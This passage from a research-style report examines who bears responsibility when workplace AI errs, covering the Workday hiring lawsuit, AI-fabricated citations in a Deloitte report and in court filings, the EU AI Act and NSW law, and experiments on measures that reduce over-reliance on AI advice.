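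An agent usually acts under the control of whoever appointed it, but this rule is hard to apply to software when employers cannot see how it ranks people. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers still have enough control because they can switch features off, audit the results, override individual decisions or end the contract. In agency law, a right to control counts even if nobody uses it. This test is much looser than Matthias's, so on Chang's account the law can hold someone liable for a decision that nobody could have predicted.

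Several later rulings have gone against Workday. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed older applicants across the country to bring their age claims together. On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability, but Lin held that it could be directly liable for its own part in hiring, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The court refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims in the latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reported on 6 July.

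On 10 November, Workday again tried to limit the case, asking Lin to split up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to bar applicants from suing as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the group. It also says applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

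No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated, and this may be hard to prove. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in May 2026 another judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that there have been few lawsuits over such tools, possibly because many applicants do not know that employers use them. Even if the law makes somebody liable, an applicant may be unable to find out who that is or what they did.

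### A partial refund for a government report

In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that the consulting firm Deloitte Australia had written under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

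In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

Unlike Air Canada, Deloitte did not publicly argue that the software was responsible. This fits the view that deployers must answer for their AI, but the refund was a commercial settlement and sets no legal precedent. The refund also does not show whether anyone inside the firm took the blame, or whether that person had been given time to check the references. An outside expert who happened to know the field found the errors, and a client with a less public report might never have found similar ones.

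### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Courts have been much more willing to punish individuals when lawyers cite cases that AI has made up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document citing several non-existent decisions from ChatGPT, and stood by them after the other side could not find them. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using AI was not improper in itself, but that lawyers had a duty to make sure their filings were accurate.

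The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about such filings from around the world, which had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of lawyers punished by courts. The database also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

These lawyers had much more control than Elish's operators. A lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists, and signing a court document means vouching for it. A claims handler with eight minutes to review a thick file has less control, even though both signed off on a machine's mistake.

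Judges have also begun to consider what the lawyers' employers did. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama federal judge removed three lawyers from a case after one had added invented citations from ChatGPT and the other two had not checked them. The judge did not punish their firm, which had warned its staff about such use of AI. In the same year, the High Court in England heard two cases together. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court said that guidance for lawyers was not enough alone and that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to prevent misuse. Warning staff may therefore be enough to protect an employer in one court but not in another.

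### How the cases bear on the dispute

| Case | Who has paid or may have to pay | Whether an individual took the blame | Whether that person could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Air Canada | No | – |
| Workday's screening software | Undecided; Workday is the defendant | No | – |
| Deloitte Australia's report | Deloitte, in part | Not publicly | – |
| Invented citations | Lawyers and sometimes their firms | Yes | Yes, usually within minutes |
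| Uber's test car | Uber, in a settlement | Yes, the safety driver | Probably, by watching the road |

An unpredictable machine did not leave the injured party with nobody to pursue in any of these cases. This counts against Matthias's claim as it applies to legal liability, but less as it applies to moral blame, which a refund does not settle. The cases are also a biased sample. People sue when they know something went wrong and can identify a defendant, so cases where nobody can be held responsible are the least likely to reach a court.

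The criminal case supports Elish's argument more strongly than the civil cases, where claimants usually prefer to sue an organisation with money. Workers may still take the blame in ways that don't appear in court records, such as a poor appraisal or dismissal.

### What the law requires of deployers

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers and deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support.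 Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review reports that both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk systems built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new timetable covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include both articles.

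Even then, these duties might not apply to the imaginary insurer. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that screens job applicants or evaluates workers, and software that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but it does not mention insurance claims. The software that reads the handler's files is therefore probably not high-risk, though a system that scored the handler's performance probably would be.

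New South Wales has passed a law that deals more directly with workload. The law received assent on 18 February, according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, a page by the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW. It defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Businesses must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of these systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

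A new section, 21A, applies the same standard to systems that allocate work. The NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the version that passed the lower house, required businesses to consider whether allocating work in this way creates any of four risks:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
- excessive or unreasonable measures of performance
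- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination.

Parliament amended the bill before passing it, but LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* describes the same four kinds of risk in the Act. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* reports that most of the changes cannot start until at least a month after the regulator issues guidelines on inspecting these systems, so the main duties did not start with assent. Holding Redlich's *NSW Government Bulletin* (2026) notes that section 21A still had no start date on 28 May.

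Once in force, section 21A could cover the handler's quota if the insurer's software assigns the 60 claims a day. If a manager sets the quota and a colleague assigns the files, the section might not apply, though employers already have a general duty to protect their staff's health. The law would also let holders of a work safety entry permit, typically union officials, require the insurer to help them inspect the software if they suspect a breach. That could give handlers some of the evidence that Mobley has struggled to get. But the law protects workers, so it gives no right to compensation to a claimant who loses money because the handler was rushed.

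Other governments are adding duties. On 27 May 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law that imposes obligations on employers who use automated technology in employment decisions, according to Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*. In July, Australia's national safety body warned in guidance that new AI at work can create or change safety risks, according to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*.

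### Whether a human sign-off gives real control

Critics of human oversight rules object that such rules can produce a person to blame without giving that person any real control. An insurer can satisfy a simple rule by having the handler approve every refusal. If the handler has no time to read the files, this approval does little to prevent mistakes, but it identifies someone to punish for them. It may even make matters worse, because claimants and regulators will assume that someone has checked. Even the right to overrule the computer can mean little in practice, as the Polish job centre clerks hardly ever used it.

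Supporters of oversight can reply that this is an argument against bad oversight. An insurer could give the handler twenty minutes for each file, access to the original documents and the right to reject a recommendation without missing a target. Article 26 already requires more than a signature, including competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, although a regulator could reasonably decide that "necessary support" includes it. The New South Wales law deals with workload, but to protect the worker's health. Neither law expressly requires that the handler have enough time to make a good decision.

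An organisation may also be unable to avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having a person approve the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing an automated credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Time and authority will not always be enough for a person to catch an AI's errors. Shaw and Nave's volunteers followed wrong advice even though they had no deadline, and a person may be unable to judge a prediction that combines hundreds of factors, however long they have. In such cases, the deployer should not present the person's approval as a safeguard and has little justification for blaming them when the prediction is wrong.

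The fairest approach is to assign blame according to how much control each person had, so responsibility for the same mistake can fall on different people. Suppose an insurer's software misreads a policy date and a claims handler approves the mistaken refusal. If the correct date was in the file and the handler had twenty minutes but did not open it, much of the blame is theirs. If the date was in the file but the quota allowed only eight minutes, most of the blame belongs to the manager who set the quota knowing that such a file takes twenty. If the date was not in the file, the handler is not to blame, and the insurer should find out whether better testing would have exposed the fault. The insurer should pay the claimant in all three cases. To show which case applies, the handler may need records that only the insurer has, such as how long the file was open and who approved the quota.

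## Which measures reduce the risks, and at what cost

Several measures make people less likely to follow bad advice from AI, but people still follow much of it. Most of these measures also take time, irritate users or make people reject more good advice. The evidence on reducing anxiety is weaker and comes mainly from surveys.

The three views differ on how much of the time saved an employer can keep. The imaginary claims handler needs twenty minutes to assess a thick file without the software and twelve with it, but the insurer allows eight. On the tool view, even the cut from twenty minutes to twelve is risky, because the handler saves that time by skipping the reading that keeps them alert and skilled. On the management view, the insurer can keep that cut but must allow the full twelve minutes. On the benefit view, the insurer should find out which kinds of claim the software gets wrong,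 so that handlers can check those and approve the rest quickly.

### Paying for accuracy and giving immediate feedback

People may check advice more carefully if they are paid for accuracy and quickly learn of their mistakes. Shaw and Nave tested this in their third experiment. They recruited 450 people online to answer trick problems with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. The researchers randomly chose 238 of them to earn 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 received neither the money nor the feedback. Everyone also answered one problem without the chatbot.

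| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Accuracy without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the share of the chatbot's wrong advice that people rejected, though they still followed most of the wrong advice. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, so they had not simply become suspicious of all its advice.

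Much of the improvement had little to do with AI, because accuracy rose by 22 points even on the problem without it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points without pay and feedback (42.4 − 30.7) and about 19 points with them (64.2 − 45.5). The larger drop could be chance, but the results give no sign that pay and feedback made wrong advice less harmful. People who worked harder got more answers right on their own, so wrong advice could mislead them more often. By the calculation used for the earlier experiments, the chatbot had to be right about 31% of the time to help people without pay and feedback, and about 53% of the time to help people with them. An employer whose staff are already careful therefore needs more accurate software to improve their decisions.

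Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so their experiment cannot show which mattered more. Pay alone had little effect when Marcoccia and colleagues asked people questions about films. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people with more at stake took longer to decide, but tended to give up right answers for wrong advice more often.

Extra pay may help professionals less, because many already care about getting the answer right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their own work. The review suggests that many laboratory participants have no incentive to check, especially online workers who earn more by finishing quickly.

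Immediate feedback is rare at work because it requires someone to know the right answer already. Shaw and Nave had the answer to every puzzle, but an insurer uses software and a handler because it doesn't yet know the right decision on a new claim. An appeal may reveal a mistake, but it may come months later, when the handler no longer remembers the file.

The insurer could mix in old claims whose correct answers it knows and tell handlers immediately whether they got them right. Three such claims in a daily quota of 60 would take up 5% of the day. If the software is wrong on one claim in ten, a handler would see one of its mistakes in these claims only about every three days. The insurer could show handlers mistakes more often by choosing more claims that the software got wrong, but handlers might then think the software is less accurate than it is and start ignoring good advice.

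### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that makes people stop and think before they can accept a recommendation. Doctors and pilots used checklists and "time-outs" for this purpose long before Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested the idea with AI in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

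The researchers compared three forcing designs with ordinary designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the first forcing design, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the second, they decided first and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
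|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think cut over-reliance by a quarter, but they still did much worse than people without AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. Forcing also made no significant difference to accuracy across all meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing seems to have made them reject some good advice too.

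If so, its value depends on how often the AI is wrong. Forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 ÷ 24). With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate. Forcing may still be worthwhile where following a wrong recommendation is much more serious than ignoring a right one.

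Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so an employer that chooses the design its staff like best may choose one that protects them poorly. The improvement was clearest among people who enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, the share of their decisions that were fully correct, including the choice of the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. Among other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

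People using language models may have to review a long document instead of a single suggestion. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to judge an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither.

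People prompted to look for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those prompted to consider changes missed the most. This was the only significant difference in over-reliance, so looking for assumptions was not clearly better than having no prompt. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that looking for assumptions reduced accuracy compared with no prompt. But the labels in the paper may be reversed, because the same adjusted analysis shows people doing better on plans with errors, the opposite of the unadjusted results.

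In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant complained that the question about changes "interrupted my thought process", but only one of the 12 preferred having no prompt. Participants in the main experiment rated the two prompts together as the most helpful option, although this combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

Other trials have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In a medical trial without AI, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* found no clear benefit, partly because participants did not engage properly with the tool. The tool had seemed to improve people's thinking in interviews, where a researcher was watching. Employees who face the same prompt 60 times a day may also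 learn to click through it.

Some measures take more time than others. A 30-second wait on each of 60 claims a day adds up to half an hour, while deciding before seeing the advice could reduce the handler's output by about a quarter, judging by Swaroop and colleagues' experiment. Zhi and colleagues found that thinking first helped when people had enough time. Given 30 minutes, people who used a language model only at the end wrote essays that were less one-sided than those of people who never used one, and they did not make fewer arguments.

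An employer can also slow people down only where AI output may be wrong or incomplete. Fortune (2024) describes an experiment in which a tool highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI-written text. People found more of them with the heaviest highlighting but took longer, while lighter highlighting seemed to offer a better balance between errors found and time taken.

### Giving people more information about the advice

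A less intrusive approach, called *transparency*, is to show people why the AI recommends something. Its weakness is that people need time to read the information. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. More information helped people judge the advice more accurately, but the shorter deadline still made their judgments worse and made the workload feel heavier. Transparency did not reduce this harm, so an employer cannot treat it as a substitute for giving people more time.

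Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how much information to see also did not improve accuracy compared with showing them a fixed amount.

Written explanations often make little difference. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted others' incomes or whether offenders would reoffend. Two ways of showing them a language model's analysis had no significant effect on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people making parole decisions agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations about fairness and 56.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

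Explanations may help only if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. For example, if the AI says a policy has expired, a link to the page that shows the date lets the handler check it in seconds. Three paragraphs of explanation give the handler more to read and may persuade them even if the date is wrong.

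A more promising option is to warn people about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, plus a rating and traffic-light colour for each case. These were based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. Physicians shown the note and ratings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

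People who hold the benefit view hope to keep most of the speed, and these signals support that hope because they take little time to read. Suppose the insurer's software flags six of the handler's 60 claims as doubtful. The handler could spend 20 minutes on each of those and 6 minutes 40 seconds on each of the other 54, and still finish in eight hours.

The traffic light works only if it flags most of the mistakes. Errors that researchers insert may be easier for other models to spot than errors that all the models tend to make. If the models miss an error, a green light on a bad recommendation could do harm, as when readers of mammograms overlooked cancers that the software had not marked. The trial also combined the traffic light with a note on accuracy, so it cannot show whether the light would have worked alone.

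Employers can also make it easier to correct the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If the handler can approve a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, the insurer's form makes wrong refusals more likely to stand. Making both choices equally easy costs little and takes no time from the handler.

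### Holding people accountable

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check the evidence first. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from over-relying on automation.

The results for professional pilots were weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable in a flight simulator did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* also reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so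 an employer cannot assume that telling staff they are accountable will have the same effect.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. All these experiments used older kinds of automated aid. Checking a language model's summary of a long file also takes longer than checking a cockpit instrument, and accountability helps only if people can do the check.

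Accountability may also encourage people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, and fear of blame can push them towards AI as well as away from it. In an article from Penn State, the radiology researcher Grayson Baird warns that radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, "this will be used against you". Agreeing may then lead to unnecessary follow-up tests for the patient.

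The other cost is anxiety. Engineers at SoftHouse worried about answering for code they could not fully understand. Medical Economics reports a similar but untested warning from Shefali Patil and colleagues, who argue that making physicians fully accountable for AI errors could increase burnout and mistakes. The handler would probably find it less stressful to answer for opening the file than for every wrong outcome, because they fully control only the first. Holding them responsible for opening it would be fair only if the quota left time to do so.

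Making a specific person responsible for the final check may help more than telling everyone to be careful. Naming a safety lead helped more in teams of AI agents, but researchers still need to test this with human staff.

### Training, consultation and leadership

Training could reduce over-reliance by teaching people where AI fails, and reduce anxiety by helping them understand it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people randomly assigned to AI training scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for those who were not. The largest improvement was in understanding data. The groups did not differ significantly on questions about recognising AI persuasion or its influence on them. A higher literacy score also does not necessarily mean that people make better decisions with AI.

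Physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* were still susceptible to flawed advice after 20 hours of training. But that trial had no untrained group for comparison, and neither did a related trial of 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*.

Twenty hours of training takes two and a half working days, enough time for a handler with a quota of 60 claims a day to close 150. An employer that gives up this much working time should test whether the training works by training half its staff first, then giving both halves the same set of past claims, including some the software got wrong. General lessons about AI may be less useful than practice with the mistakes the employer's own software makes.

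Leadership may affect anxiety, but the evidence comes only from surveys. Wang, Liu and Luo (2026) surveyed 497 employees in three rounds for *How does human-AI collaboration task complexity affect employee work engagement?* Employees whose work with AI was more complex tended to be more anxious about learning the technology, and anxious employees tended to be less engaged. This link was weaker among people who were confident in their ability to use AI (AI self-efficacy). People with humble leaders, who listen to staff and value their contributions, tended to have more of this confidence.

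Wang and colleagues interpret humble leadership as a resource that helps people cope with demanding work, which fits the job demands-resources model and the management view. However, confident employees may elicit better behaviour from their managers or describe them more favourably. Better-run firms may also have humbler managers, clearer rules and easier software. The survey makes it plausible that humble leadership reduces anxiety, but does not show that training managers in humility would do so.

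Consulting staff before deployment makes sense because handlers know which files take twenty minutes and which mistakes customers notice, and they may feel less threatened by a system they helped to shape. The evidence here also comes from surveys, such as those by Tarafdar, Ragu-Nathan and colleagues on technostress and by Mao and Zhou on fear of replacement. Neither shows that consultation leads to better decisions. Consultation takes staff time and delays the launch, and staff may ask for a lower quota. If the insurer has already ruled out a lower quota, consulting staff may make them more cynical.

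Staff can also protect their confidence at little extra cost, for example by using AI to develop their own ideas instead of pasting its text.

### Where a measure that helps with one risk makes another worse

Several remedies for over-reliance increase under-reliance. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate instead of recommending an answer reduced over-reliance but made people ignore more good advice, whether or not the AI was usually accurate. An AI that recommended answers directly had the opposite effects. A third version, which only analysed the evidence, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance when the AI was less accurate.

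EU law may involve the same trade-off. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the law's focus on automation bias could make human supervisors systematically biased against AI. The paper suggests that lawmakers may have accepted this because they preferred human mistakes to transferring power to machines. An insurer's customers might object if this bias led to more of their valid claims being rejected.

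Other conflicts arise when measures meant to improve decisions burden staff. Forcing staff to reflect without lowering their quota leaves them less time for everything else, and holding them accountable without giving them enough time may frighten them without improving their checks. The best combination to try first is probably to make corrections easy, link each recommendation to its evidence and flag doubtful cases, because these measures add the least to staff's workload. Handlers would still need practice to keep their own skills.

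The table rates the evidence for each effect. "Strong" means several experiments agree, and "moderate" means at least one randomised experiment found a clear effect. "Weak" means the evidence comes from surveys, interviews, or experiments with conflicting or uncertain results. "Untested" means the effect is plausible but supported only by reasoning, and a dash means there is too little evidence to suggest an effect.

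| Measure | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Harm from hurry | Anxiety and strain | Confidence or responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay with immediate feedback | Reduces (moderate) | Reduces slightly (moderate) | – | – | – |
| Forced reflection | Reduces in some experiments (moderate) | May increase (weak) | May increase if the quota stays the same (untested) | Makes the system seem more complex (moderate) | May protect confidence (untested) |
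| Devil's advocate AI | Reduces (moderate) | Increases (moderate) | – | – | – |
| More information about the advice | Mixed results (weak) | Mixed results (weak) | Does not offset it (moderate) | – | – |
| Warnings on doubtful cases | Probably reduces (moderate) | – | May reduce by directing attention (untested) | – | – |
| Accountability | Reduces in students, unclear in pilots (weak) | May increase where people fear blame for using AI (weak) | – | May increase (weak) | May strengthen responsibility (untested) |
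| AI training | Does not eliminate (moderate) | – | – | May reduce (weak, surveys only) | Raises AI literacy (moderate) |
| Consultation and humble leadership | – | – | – | May reduce (weak, surveys only) | May raise AI self-efficacy (weak, surveys only) |
| More time for each decision | Unclear (weak) | Unclear (weak) | Reduces (strong) | May reduce (weak) | – |
| Developing ideas with AI instead of pasting | – | – | – | – | Avoids a short-term loss of confidence (moderate) |
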